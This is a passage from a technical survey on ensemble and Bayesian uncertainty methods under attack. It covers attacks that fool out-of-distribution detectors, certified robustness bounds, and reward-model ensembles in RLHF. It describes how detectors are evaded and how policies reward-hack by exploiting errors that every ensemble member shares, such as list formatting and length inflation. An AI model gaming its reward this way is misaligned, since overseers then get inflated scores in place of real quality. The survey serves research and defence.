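Such matches can exist because a network compresses its input. The ImageNet classifier ResNet-18 turns 150,528 pixel values into 512 features. If the network were linear, $z = Wx$, at least 150,016 independent directions of change in the input would leave all the features unchanged. Liang and colleagues altered a chest X-ray by a root-mean-square average of at most about three brightness levels per pixel, and the network's features then nearly matched those for photographs of ordinary objects.

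The same count suggests that extra ensemble members offer little protection. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and each member has ten logits, so five members impose only 50 conditions. An ensemble would need 308 members before its logits outnumbered the pixel values. The count does not prove that a match exists for every pair of images, because real networks are not linear and pixel values have limits, but it shows how much freedom the attacker has.

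Liang and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 ensemble, starting from images of random noise. They allowed an $\ell_2$ change of 10, or about 0.18 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, and up to 10,000 steps. The altered images still looked like noise. The detector, which used predictive entropy, had an AUROC of 0.500, no better than guessing.

Successful copying should produce an AUROC of 0.500, because if each noise image matches a different test image, the two sets have the same distribution of scores and no threshold can separate them. An attacker who wanted acceptance every time could do better by always copying the same confident photograph.

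Liang and colleagues built their ensemble from networks that another group had trained to resist attacks, because the team that introduced deep ensembles had not released code or trained models. The paper mentions six networks but names only five, and the names indicate that they differed in their training settings rather than in their random starts, as in a standard deep ensemble. Together they classified 89.85% of test images correctly. Adversarial training should have made them harder to fool than ordinary networks, so the result probably extends to a standard ensemble, although the paper did not test one.

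Eight other detectors also had AUROCs near or below 0.5 in at least some settings. The attack failed against a method that models the density of the raw pixels, because that method does not compress the image first. In one experiment on an energy-based model, which is trained to tell real images from ones it generates, attacks that started from random noise often produced pictures that resembled CIFAR-10 objects. Accepting such a picture is not clearly a mistake, so Liang and colleagues started from a colour spiral instead when attacking that model.

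### Why Bayesian averaging might resist gradients

A Bayesian neural network is a Bayesian mixture over possible settings of the network's weights. In practice, it averages the predictions of networks sampled from the posterior, so it is an ensemble with a principled rule for choosing members. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) proved that, under idealised conditions, the average gradient an attacker would follow is zero.

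The proof assumes the data lie on a smooth surface within the space of all possible inputs. Natural images, for example, occupy only a tiny part of the space of pixel values.

1. With unlimited data and a sufficiently large network, training reduces the loss to zero everywhere on the surface.
2. The loss therefore does not change along the surface, and any remaining gradient must point away from it.
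3. For any network with such a gradient, there is another that makes the same predictions on the surface but has the opposite gradient. One can construct it by adding a function that is zero on the surface and has the required slope just off it.
4. Both networks fit the data equally well. If the prior favours neither, they have equal posterior weight, and their gradients cancel.

In symbols, at almost every point *x* on the surface,

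$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim p(w \mid D)}\big[\nabla_x L(x, w)\big] = 0,$$

where *w* stands for the weights, *D* for the training data and *L* for the loss.

A simplified example with two networks shows why this might also help to detect attacks. Suppose that each network's logit for the correct class, relative to the only other class, is $1 + ad$, where $d$ is the distance from the surface and $a$ is the network's slope. If the slopes are 2 and −2, then at a distance of 2 the networks give the correct class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.05. The average is 0.52, so the ensemble still predicts the correct class, but the mutual information is 0.58 nats, so a disagreement detector would probably flag the input. If the slopes are −2 and −1, the probabilities at the same distance are 0.05 and 0.27. The average prediction is then wrong, and the mutual information is only 0.05 nats.

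The protection depends on opposite slopes being equally common, which ordinary training does not ensure. If independently trained networks learn the same fragile features, their slopes will tend to have the same sign. Carbone and colleagues warn that training members on random resamples of the data will not ensure it either, because resampling makes the members differ along the surface but not away from it.

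A zero gradient also gives less protection than it seems to. In the example with opposite slopes, the average loss rises in both directions, from 0.31 on the surface to 1.53 at a distance of 2, even though its slope on the surface is zero. PGD's random starting point is almost certainly off the surface, where the theorem doesn't apply. An attacker can also follow the gradient of a single sampled network. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), a follow-up, states that each sampled network may be vulnerable even when the average gradient vanishes.

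Real networks meet none of the theorem's conditions exactly. Their data and size are limited, their prior is not flat, and their predictions average a limited number of samples from an approximate posterior. Carbone and colleagues still expected considerable protection. On a small artificial dataset, the average gradient shrank as they added training points and parameters, and on MNIST it shrank as they averaged more samples. They also reported that their Bayesian networks withstood both single-step attacks and PGD.

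### What the corrected experiments found

In *Attacking Bayes* (2024), Feng, Rudner and colleagues examined the code behind these results and repeated the attacks on MNIST. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is a slow sampling method that approaches the true posterior if it runs long enough. Variational inference is a faster approximation. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Method and attack | Reported (%) | After corrections (%) |
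|---|---|---|
| HMC, one step | 96.0 | 11.62 |
| HMC, 40 steps of PGD | 97.0 | 2.19 |
| Variational inference, one step | 93.6 | 51.45 |
| Variational inference, 40 steps of PGD | 93.8 | 0.07 |

One error was that the attack code applied the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, to network outputs that were already probabilities. With ten classes, this squeezes every probability into the range from 0.085 to 0.23, so the loss is nearly the same for confident and uncertain predictions. The logits were also so large that the gradient came out as zero for many images. This gradient masking was caused by arithmetic, not by Bayesian averaging.

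The code also averaged the networks' separate gradients, whereas Feng and colleagues differentiated the loss of the average prediction. For an untargeted attack, Feng and colleagues' method weights each network by the probability it still gives to the true label, so it concentrates on networks that the attack has not yet fooled. In the theorem's limit, the two gradients are the same because every network makes the same prediction on the data surface. In practice, the networks differ, and the choice of gradient affects the attack's strength.

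Feng and colleagues argue that the theorem does not explain the reported robustness, which disappeared when they corrected the code. They do not dispute the theorem itself.

They found similar problems in Smith and Gal's 2018 experiment, which used Monte Carlo dropout to detect attacked pictures of cats and dogs. The code again applied the softmax twice. It also left the network's normalisation layers in training mode, so the statistics of each batch could reveal whether it held clean or attacked images. Finally, it limited the noisy comparison images to values between 0 and 1 on a scale that ran to 255, which made them nearly identical. After corrections, detection was no better than chance, and epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty.

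A longer attack on this network did run into shrinking gradients. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by first attacking the network with dropout switched off, then lowering the uncertainty from there. Accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector failed.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether Bayesian networks could detect images from another dataset. Half of the inputs were familiar, and the other half were OOD images that counted as errors. The system rejected the most uncertain inputs first, and the researchers averaged its accuracy on the remaining inputs as the share rejected rose from 0 to 99%. By this measure, a perfect detector scores about 85%, random rejection scores 50%, and a detector that rejects every familiar image first scores about 15%. The paper gives 87.5% and 12.5% as the extremes, which would be right only if accuracy changed linearly with the share rejected.

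The attack altered only the OOD images, using 40 steps of PGD to lower their predictive entropy. The perturbation budget was 0.3 for FashionMNIST and 8/255 for SVHN.

| Method | MNIST against FashionMNIST, no attack (%) | Under attack (%) | CIFAR-10 against SVHN, no attack (%) | Under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 83.9 | 47.2 | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.9 | 20.0 | 77.5 | 15.3 |
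| Variational inference | 83.9 | 18.0 | 79.2 | 15.3 |
| Function-space variational inference | 84.1 | 15.5 | 80.5 | 15.2 |

Function-space variational inference, a newer method, approximates a distribution over a network's predictions instead of its weights. It performed best of the three methods on unattacked SVHN images, but under attack all three got near the worst possible score, rejecting nearly every familiar image before any of the altered ones.

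HMC did better, scoring 47.2%, which was slightly worse than random rejection but far above the minimum. In a separate test, Feng and colleagues mixed clean MNIST digits with copies altered by a two-stage attack, which used 40 steps to cause an error and 40 more to lower the uncertainty. HMC scored 60.2%, above random rejection, while the other three methods scored between 17.5% and 27.3%. On FashionMNIST, HMC scored lower in this test, at 41.3%.

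HMC's advantage is consistent with Carbone and colleagues' argument, since HMC comes closest to the true posterior. It may also be due to the attack, which used only ten posterior samples at each step and which the researchers did not try to optimise further. HMC gave the predicted labels no comparable protection, and ordinary PGD reduced its accuracy on MNIST to 0.57%. The network had only about 100,000 parameters, and Feng and colleagues could not feasibly run HMC on a larger one. It is not yet known whether HMC's advantage would grow with more data and parameters, as the theorem suggests.

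## Robust training and certificates

Developers can make a detector harder to fool by including attacked out-of-distribution inputs in its training data, though this helps less than the first papers claimed. They can also train a network so that its confidence provably stays below a limit under every attack within a stated distance of a given input. If every member of an ensemble has such a limit, the average of their predictions has one too, but this does not prove that the members disagree.

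### Training on perturbed outliers

Outlier exposure trains a classifier on familiar images and on a large collection of unrelated ones, called outliers. The classifier learns the correct labels for the familiar images and learns to spread its probability evenly over the classes for the outliers. It then detects ordinary OOD images well, but a small perturbation can restore its confidence. ALOE, a method from Jiefeng Chen, Yixuan Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, attacks both kinds of image during training. It chooses the network's weights to minimise

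$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{in}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} J\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{out}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} J\big(f(x+\delta),u\big)\Big],$$

where $J$ is the cross-entropy, $u$ gives every class the same probability, and λ sets the weight on the outliers. In practice, PGD approximates each inner maximum.

Both terms matter because an attacker can make an in-distribution image look like an outlier or an outlier look in-distribution. *HALO* (2025) illustrates this with points on a plane, where two in-distribution classes lie between two regions of outliers. A detector that resists every allowed perturbation exists for this example, but the example suggests that adversarial training for classification alone does not find it. Training has to include attacks on both in-distribution data and outliers.

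The choice of outliers also affects the result. Most images in a random collection are easy to tell from the familiar ones, so training on them leaves the detector's boundary loose. *ATOM* (2020), from the same team as ALOE, therefore selects outliers close to the boundary. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) warns that such methods depend heavily on the quality of the outliers, and that adding outliers to adversarial training may make the network generalise worse on familiar data.

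### Detection under a direct attack

*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) argued that earlier evaluations had used very small perturbations or had attacked the wrong part of the system. OSAD is a defence that trains a network to remove perturbations from its internal features. An attack on its labels cut CIFAR-10 accuracy to 41.9% but left the detector's AUROC at 81.3%, while an attack on the detection score cut the AUROC to 54.4%.

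The researchers then attacked each detector's own score using PGD, with a budget of 8/255. Their alternative, ATD, trains a separate network to tell familiar images from outliers, using features from a classifier that already resists attacks. The network is trained on attacked familiar images, attacked outliers and artificial features from a generator.

The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. The last row comes from *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026). Its experiments used the same budget but different OOD datasets, so the row can't be used to rank its method, ROSS, against the others.

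| Detector | PGD steps | No attack (%) | Familiar images attacked (%) | OOD images attacked (%) | Both attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, feature distance | 10 | 99.5 | 13.6 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| ALOE, highest class probability | 10 | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
| ATOM | 100 | 98.3 | 15.6 | 44.7 | 6.7 |
| ATD | 100 | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 |
| ROSS, on an entropy-based score | 40 | 84.7 | 56.9 | 54.3 | – |

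The detector that performed best without an attack scored every OOD image as more likely to be in-distribution than every in-distribution image when the attacker could alter both. ALOE did better but still performed worse than chance. ATOM, which trains only against attacks on OOD images, had little protection when the attacker altered in-distribution images.

ATD was attacked with ten times as many steps as ALOE and still did best, but its figures may be too high. The attack used only one random starting point, and robust training flattens the confidence around outliers, which can leave PGD without a gradient. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) met this problem when they attacked ATOM in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*. They combined several versions of PGD with a gradient-free search and used varied starting points, including a lower-contrast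 copy of the image. With a budget of only 0.01, or about 2.5/255, they reduced the AUROC of a retrained ATOM to between 20% and 24% on three sets of OOD photographs. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used plain PGD with a budget three times as large, and ATOM's AUROC was still 44.7%. The models and test sets differed, but the gap suggests that plain PGD can miss much of a detector's weakness.

ROSS needs no retraining. It adds random noise to 25 copies of an image, takes the median of their scores, and gives a bonus if the median is high and the scores vary little. The spread among noisy copies plays a similar role to disagreement among ensemble members. Under attacks on OOD images, ROSS raised the AUROC of the underlying score from 3.5% to 54.3%, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, every version of ROSS had an AUROC below 50% at this attack budget.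 These attacks followed the gradient of the underlying score, so an attack that directly targeted the median and the spread could do more damage.

*RODEO* (2025) generates its own outliers, which are meant to be varied and close to the familiar data but still distinguishable from it. It then adversarially trains a classifier to separate the two, and reports significantly better detection under attack.

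### Proving a limit on confidence

All of these figures depend on the attack, and a stronger one could lower them. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) instead proves limits on a network's confidence for every image within a given distance of an OOD image. Its method, GOOD, uses interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest value each unit in the network could take.

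1. Give each pixel the interval from $x-\epsilon$ to $x+\epsilon$.
2. For the upper limit of a unit in the next layer, multiply each positive weight by its input's upper limit and each negative weight by its input's lower limit, then add the results and the unit's constant term. Swap the limits to get the lower one.
3. Apply the unit's activation function to both limits.
4. Repeat layer by layer, then limit how far each class's logit can lead every other.

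For example, suppose a unit computes $2a-3b$ from two pixels, $a=0.5$ and $b=0.2$, and ε is 0.1. Its upper limit is $2(0.6)-3(0.1)=0.9$ and its lower limit is $2(0.4)-3(0.3)=-0.1$. If the activation function replaces negative values with zero, the unit's output lies between 0 and 0.9.

The final step turns limits on the logits into a limit on confidence. If no logit can lead any other by more than $v$, then with $K$ classes

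$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \max_c\, p(c\mid x')\le\frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-v}}.$$

With ten classes and a maximum lead of 1, the confidence cannot exceed 23%. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a chimpanzee photograph shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has no chimpanzee class. The classifier provably gives no class more than 22.7% confidence on any image within a distance of 0.01 of the photograph.

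The limits are valid but can be loose because the method treats units as if they varied independently. If two units copy the same pixel, whose value lies between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero, but the computed interval runs from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up with depth, so GOOD uses a fairly shallow network and trains it to make the computed limits small on outliers. Some training outliers showed objects from familiar classes, so one version, GOOD80, applies the worst-case penalty only to the easiest 80% of outliers in each batch.

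### Guaranteed detection and its cost

Replacing each OOD image's confidence with its proven upper limit gives a guaranteed AUROC, a lower bound that holds against any attack within the budget. GOOD achieved strong guarantees when the familiar and OOD images differed clearly. With SVHN digits as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 photographs as the OOD data, a version that penalised all outliers had a guaranteed AUROC of 97.3% at a budget of 0.03. It labelled 96.3% of the digits correctly, slightly more than an ordinary network.

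Results on CIFAR-10 were much weaker. With CIFAR-100 images as the out-of-distribution data, GOOD80 had an AUROC of 85.6% without an attack and a guaranteed AUROC of 42.3% under attacks with a budget of 0.01. Its accuracy of 90.1% matched that of the same network trained normally, but deeper networks reach about 95%, so most of the loss in accuracy comes from needing a network simple enough to certify.

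ProoD, the method of Meinke and colleagues, avoids this cost by certifying only a small separate network. That network estimates the probability $q(x)$ that an image is familiar. The system combines it with the predictions of an ordinary classifier, $r(c\mid x)$:

$$p(c\mid x)=q(x)\,r(c\mid x)+\frac{1-q(x)}{K}.$$

Even if an attacker makes the classifier completely certain, the combined confidence cannot exceed $q(x)+(1-q(x))/K$. With ten classes and a proven upper bound of 0.2 on $q(x)$, the confidence is at most 0.28. This holds for a classifier of any depth.

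Meinke and colleagues retrained GOOD and ATOM on the same outliers as ProoD. The table gives their results with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, SVHN digits as the OOD data and a budget of 0.01. The attacks changed only the OOD images.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | AUROC, no attack (%) | AUROC, attacked (%) | AUROC, guaranteed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95.01 | 93.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.91 | 97.3 | 0.0 | 0 |
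| ATOM | 93.63 | 94.4 | 24.1 | 0 |
| GOOD80 | 87.39 | 90.8 | 76.8 | 43.4 |
| ProoD | 94.99 | 98.3 | 54.1 | 53.3 |

The true worst case lies between the last two columns, which differ by less than a percentage point for ProoD. For GOOD80, it could be anywhere between 43.4% and 76.8%, so GOOD80 may be either more robust than ProoD or less robust.

ProoD keeps its accuracy but accepts a weaker guarantee in exchange for better detection of unattacked OOD images. The certified network alone had a guaranteed AUROC of 65.6% on this test, but only 72.6% without an attack. The final system therefore adds 3 to this network's logit, which multiplies its estimated odds that an image is familiar by about 20. In the example above, the limit on $q$ would rise from 0.2 to 0.83, and the limit on confidence from 0.28 to 0.85.

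With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, ProoD's guaranteed AUROC ranged from 9.0% to 22.5% across four OOD datasets. Actual attacks lowered AUROC to within a percentage point of these guarantees, so loose bounds do not explain the poor result. An operator also needs a limit on errors at a single threshold, which an AUROC guarantee does not provide. Meinke and colleagues found that no method at the time, including ProoD, could guarantee a useful limit on the false-positive rate under attack.

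### Combining certificates across members

Suppose that each member *m* of an ensemble has a proven upper limit $u_m(c)$ on its probability for class *c*, valid for every input in the same set $S(x)$. The average then has a limit too:

$$\max_{x'\in S(x)}\bar p(c\mid x')\le\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}u_m(c).$$

If five members have limits of 0.35, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the ensemble's limit is their average, 0.55. If these limits hold for every class, a system that requires an averaged probability of 0.9 must reject every input in the set. The predictive entropy is then at least 0.69 nats, so the 0.3-nat threshold from earlier examples would also reject them. The true maximum may be lower than 0.55 because the members may reach their limits on different inputs.

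One certified member can be enough to keep a small ensemble's average probability below the threshold. If the certificate limits that member's probability to 0.35 for every class and the other four members have no certificate, the average cannot exceed $(0.35+4)/5=0.87$. In an ensemble of ten, the same certificate limits the average only to 0.935, which is above the threshold. Taking the minimum of the members' probabilities instead of the average would keep the limit at 0.35 at any ensemble size.

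None of this certifies that the members will disagree. Suppose there are three classes, the five upper limits above apply to each class, and every lower limit is 0.05. All the members' intervals then include the range from 0.05 to 0.35, so every member could give the classes probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. The vote would be unanimous, and the variance and mutual information would be zero. A detector based on disagreement would accept the input, although one based on confidence or predictive entropy would reject it.

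Certifying disagreement would require at least two members to have probability intervals that don't overlap. If one member always gave a class at least 0.7 and another always gave it at most 0.35, the variance across five members would be at least $0.35^2/10$, or about 0.012. Training of the kind used in GOOD makes such a gap less likely, because the better it works, the closer every member gets to the same even spread of probability near outliers.

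Certificates do not carry over to every way of combining members. A cascade runs its members in order and returns the first certified prediction. Mangal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, showed that a cascade's prediction can change within the distance its certificate is supposed to cover. For example, the first member may certify class A at one input. At a nearby input, it may still predict A but fail to certify it, so the cascade moves on to a second member, which may certify B.

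### When an ensemble beats one model

Ensembles can also have certificates for their labels. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) notes that earlier defences based on diverse members had faced only existing attacks, without any proof. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, derived conditions under which an ensemble's label cannot change within an $\ell_2$ distance $r$. Let $d_m(x)$ be member *m*'s lead for the correct class over some other class, measured in probability. With equal weights, the label is safe if, for every other class,

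$$\Big\|\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\nabla d_m(x)\Big\|_2\le\frac{1}{r}\cdot\frac{1}{M}\sum_m d_m(x)-\beta r.$$

Here β limits how fast the members' gradients can change. If the label is safe, the same inequality must hold with $+\beta r$ in place of $-\beta r$. Smooth members, large leads and gradients that point in different directions therefore help keep the label safe.

When β is zero, the safe distance is the average lead divided by the length of the average gradient. With equal leads, this gives the same factor as the linear model of transfer. For example, two members with leads of 0.6 and gradients of length 1 at right angles have a joint safe distance of 0.85. If the leads are 0.9 and 0.3 instead, the ensemble's safe distance is still 0.85, which is less than the better member's 0.9.

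In this linear case, an ensemble is always at least as robust as its weakest member, because the length of the average gradient cannot exceed the average length of the members' gradients. To be more robust than its strongest member, it needs enough diversity to make up for the weaker members' smaller leads. Yang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, ensembles are more certifiably robust than single members, provided that the members are smooth enough. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) points out that weighting a few models equally does not guarantee the best bound, and it optimises the weights.

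Ordinary networks are not smooth enough for the theorem to be useful, so Yang and colleagues use randomised smoothing. The system adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and returns the class that the ensemble predicts most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class appears with probability $p$, the label stays the same for any change to the input smaller than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. When σ is 0.5, raising $p$ from 0.90 to 0.95 increases this distance from 0.64 to 0.82. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2022) explains that averaging members makes predictions vary less under noise, which raises $p$.

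Yang and colleagues' diversity-regularised training rewards large confidence margins and penalises pairs of members whose gradients reinforce each other. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images that are classified correctly and certified up to each distance. The ensembles have three members, and all the networks were trained adversarially.

| Model | Distance 0 (%) | 0.5 (%) | 1.0 (%) | 1.5 (%) |
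|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 68.9 | 54.4 | 34.8 | 21.9 |
| Plain ensemble | 71.8 | 57.8 | 36.2 | 24.2 |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 72.6 | 60.2 | 39.5 | 30.3 |

At a distance of 1.5, a plain ensemble adds only 2.3 points, and training for diversity adds another 6.1. All three models are more than 20 points less accurate on unattacked images than the ordinary network in the ProoD experiments. On ImageNet, diversity training lowered accuracy from 55.2% to 49.8% at a distance of 0 but raised it from 28.2% to 30.4% at a distance of 2.

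These certificates guarantee the predicted label but not the decision to reject an input. The same calculation could prove that the ensemble gives the same wrong answer for every input near an OOD image.

### The reach of a certificate

A certificate covers inputs within a chosen distance of a chosen input. Yang and colleagues warn that their certificates apply to held-out test images under limited $\ell_2$ changes and cannot guarantee robustness for all real-world inputs. An attacker who builds an image from scratch does not have to stay near any image the developer has checked.

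ProoD also has a guarantee for inputs far from the training data. As an input is multiplied by ever larger numbers, the predicted probabilities approach a uniform distribution over the classes, provided a technical condition holds, as it did in every case Meinke and colleagues checked. This corrects a known fault in ordinary networks, which tend to become more confident as the input is scaled up. But pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem gives no specific bound on the confidence for a valid image.

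The guarantee for a Bayesian mixture covers any input an attacker can choose, but it holds only under realizability, meaning that the mixture includes a correct hypothesis. A certificate doesn't need this assumption and applies to an actual trained network, but it guarantees nothing about inputs outside the region it covers.

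## Optimisation experiments: reward-model ensembles under pressure

An ensemble can face hostile inputs without a human attacker. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training pushes the language model, called the policy, towards responses that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates some kind of response, this training tends to find it, much as PGD finds an image that a classifier gets wrong. The predicted reward then keeps rising while real quality falls, which is known as reward hacking or over-optimisation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the underlying tension in estimating the objective from data and then optimising the estimate.

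The strength of the search depends on the method. Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* responses and returns the one with the highest reward. The resulting policy's KL divergence from the original is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 3.2 nats for 64 samples and only 8.4 for 12,500. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights in many small steps and can move it much further from the original, so developers usually add a KL penalty that lowers the reward as the policy moves away.

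### Three ways to combine rewards

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the members' rewards into one. If member *i* of *k* gives a response the reward $R_i$, the rules are the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty on variance:

$$\bar R=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i,\qquad \min_i R_i,\qquad \bar R-\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i\big(R_i-\bar R\big)^2.$$

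The table applies them to three responses scored by four members, with λ set to 1.

| Response | Members' rewards | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2.1, 1.9, 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.995 |
| B | 5, 5, 1, 5 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 3.9, 3.9, 3.9, 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

B ranks highest by mean score, although one member scores it far lower than the others do. C ranks highest under both the minimum and the variance penalty. If C is a bad response that all four members overrate, it ranks highest under these two cautious rules because the members' scores agree. A larger λ would not help, since C's scores have no variance to penalise.

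If every response has at least one ensemble member that does not overrate it, the minimum score never exceeds the true reward, so the response chosen by the minimum rule is worth at least its score. Response C violates this condition because every member overrates it. The imitation learner that takes the minimum over plausible policies relies on a similar condition.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who may shift weight towards the members with the lowest rewards, but pays β for each nat of KL divergence from equal weights. The resulting reward is

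$$\tilde R=-\beta\log\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-R_i/\beta}\Big).$$

The formula gives the mean when β is very large, because the adversary can then change nothing, and approaches the minimum as β approaches zero. For response C, it gives 3.9 whatever the value of β. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so a λ of 1 corresponds to a β of 0.5. For response B, the exact formula with this β gives 1.69, while the variance penalty gives 1.0. A larger λ would push B's penalised score below 1, the lowest reward any member gave it, which no weighting of the members could produce. Hahami and colleagues also point out that five members give a poor estimate of the variance, with a typical error of about 71%.

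### Gains in a controlled setting

To measure real quality cheaply, Coste and colleagues replaced human judges with a reward model of 7 billion parameters, called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They trained five smaller reward models on pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. All five used the same pretrained network and data, and differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the data. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

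With best-of-*n* sampling and reward models of 44 million parameters, all three rules improved the final gold score by about 30% over the average single reward model, and by up to 75% with noisy labels. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation with up to 12,500 samples, but the mean over-optimised when labels were noisy.

With PPO, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. The variance among members suggests why the cautious rules helped. With noisy labels, the variance rose about 2.5-fold when PPO optimised the mean, but only about 20% under the variance penalty. Optimising the mean had evidently moved the policy towards responses like B, which some members overrate and others do not.

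These results show that an ensemble can correct errors that its members do not share. Shared errors are less likely in this set-up than with human annotators, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition, apart from random flips. If human annotators consistently preferred flattering answers, for example, every member would learn that preference and there would be no disagreement to penalise.

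### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real preference data and varied both pretraining and fine-tuning. They pretrained five language models from scratch, with different random seeds, at each of three sizes up to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each model five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The three tasks were answering as a helpful assistant, summarising Reddit posts, and summarising news articles without introducing factual errors.

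On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For the largest models on Reddit summaries, mean accuracy was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, their picks differed more than half the time on both the Reddit and assistant tasks. Models that shared a pretraining seed also tended to share errors. They gave inflated scores to one another's top picks, while models with other pretraining seeds scored those picks much lower.

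An ensemble of five reward models with different pretraining seeds should therefore protect better than one of five with different fine-tuning seeds, the kind Coste and colleagues had tested. The table shows how often best-of-*n* summaries of Reddit posts, chosen with the largest reward models and the mean rule, beat the original policy's summaries. A larger reward model judged the summaries.

| Reward model | Win rate (%) |
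|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3 |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0 |

The judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those data, as the judge. Ensembles also scored higher than single models under PaLM 2, but its scores showed more over-optimisation under reinforcement learning than the first judge's had. The rule for combining the ensemble's scores mattered less than the choice of seeds. Taking the mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and taking the minimum was generally worse, although cautious rules did slightly better for smaller models on Reddit summaries.

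Ensembles that use less compute often lack this source of variety. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three scoring layers on one shared network and reported less over-optimisation than with a single reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which members resisted reward hacking better when each had its own small set of trainable parameters added throughout the network than when they differed only in the scoring layer. Both designs start from a single pretrained model, so the results on pretraining seeds suggest that their members will still share many errors.

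### Errors that every member shared

Even ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds did not prevent reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five ways in which the policies' outputs drifted far from the preference data.

- On the assistant task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members. In the preference data, the share was about 8% among both preferred and rejected answers.
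- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. The longest sequence of characters that they shared with the original post, a measure of copying, doubled as well.
- News summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, which made them vaguer and so less likely to contain a factual error.

Preferred Reddit summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones in the training data, so every ensemble member could learn to reward length, and none had training examples showing that this rule fails for very long summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation moves the policy into regions where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way. Similarly, shared features make adversarial images transfer between classifiers.

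A simple model shows how little the cautious rules can do about such an error. Suppose three members add 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points for each extra sentence, although extra sentences are worthless. For ten extra sentences, the mean is 10 and the variance is 0.67, so a variance penalty with a λ of 1 leaves 9.33. The variance grows with the square of the number of extra sentences, so the penalised score eventually falls, but only after 75 extra sentences. The minimum rises by 0.9 points per extra sentence without limit.

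Eisenstein and colleagues recommend methods that account for distance from the preference data. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) does something similar by penalising responses whose internal features are unusual compared with those of the policy before reinforcement learning. This penalty can apply even when every reward model overrates a response, but it can also penalise a real improvement that looks unusual. The attacks that copied a familiar image's features suggest that a strong optimiser might also evade it.

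### Correlated judges

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a mathematical account of these shared errors. Suppose each of *J* judges reports the true quality plus an error. The errors have mean zero, variance $\sigma^2$ and an average pairwise correlation of ρ. The error that remains after averaging the judges, $\bar e$, and the expected variance among their scores, $D$, are then

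$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{\sigma^2}{J}\big(1+(J-1)\rho\big),\qquad \mathbb{E}[D]=\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho).$$

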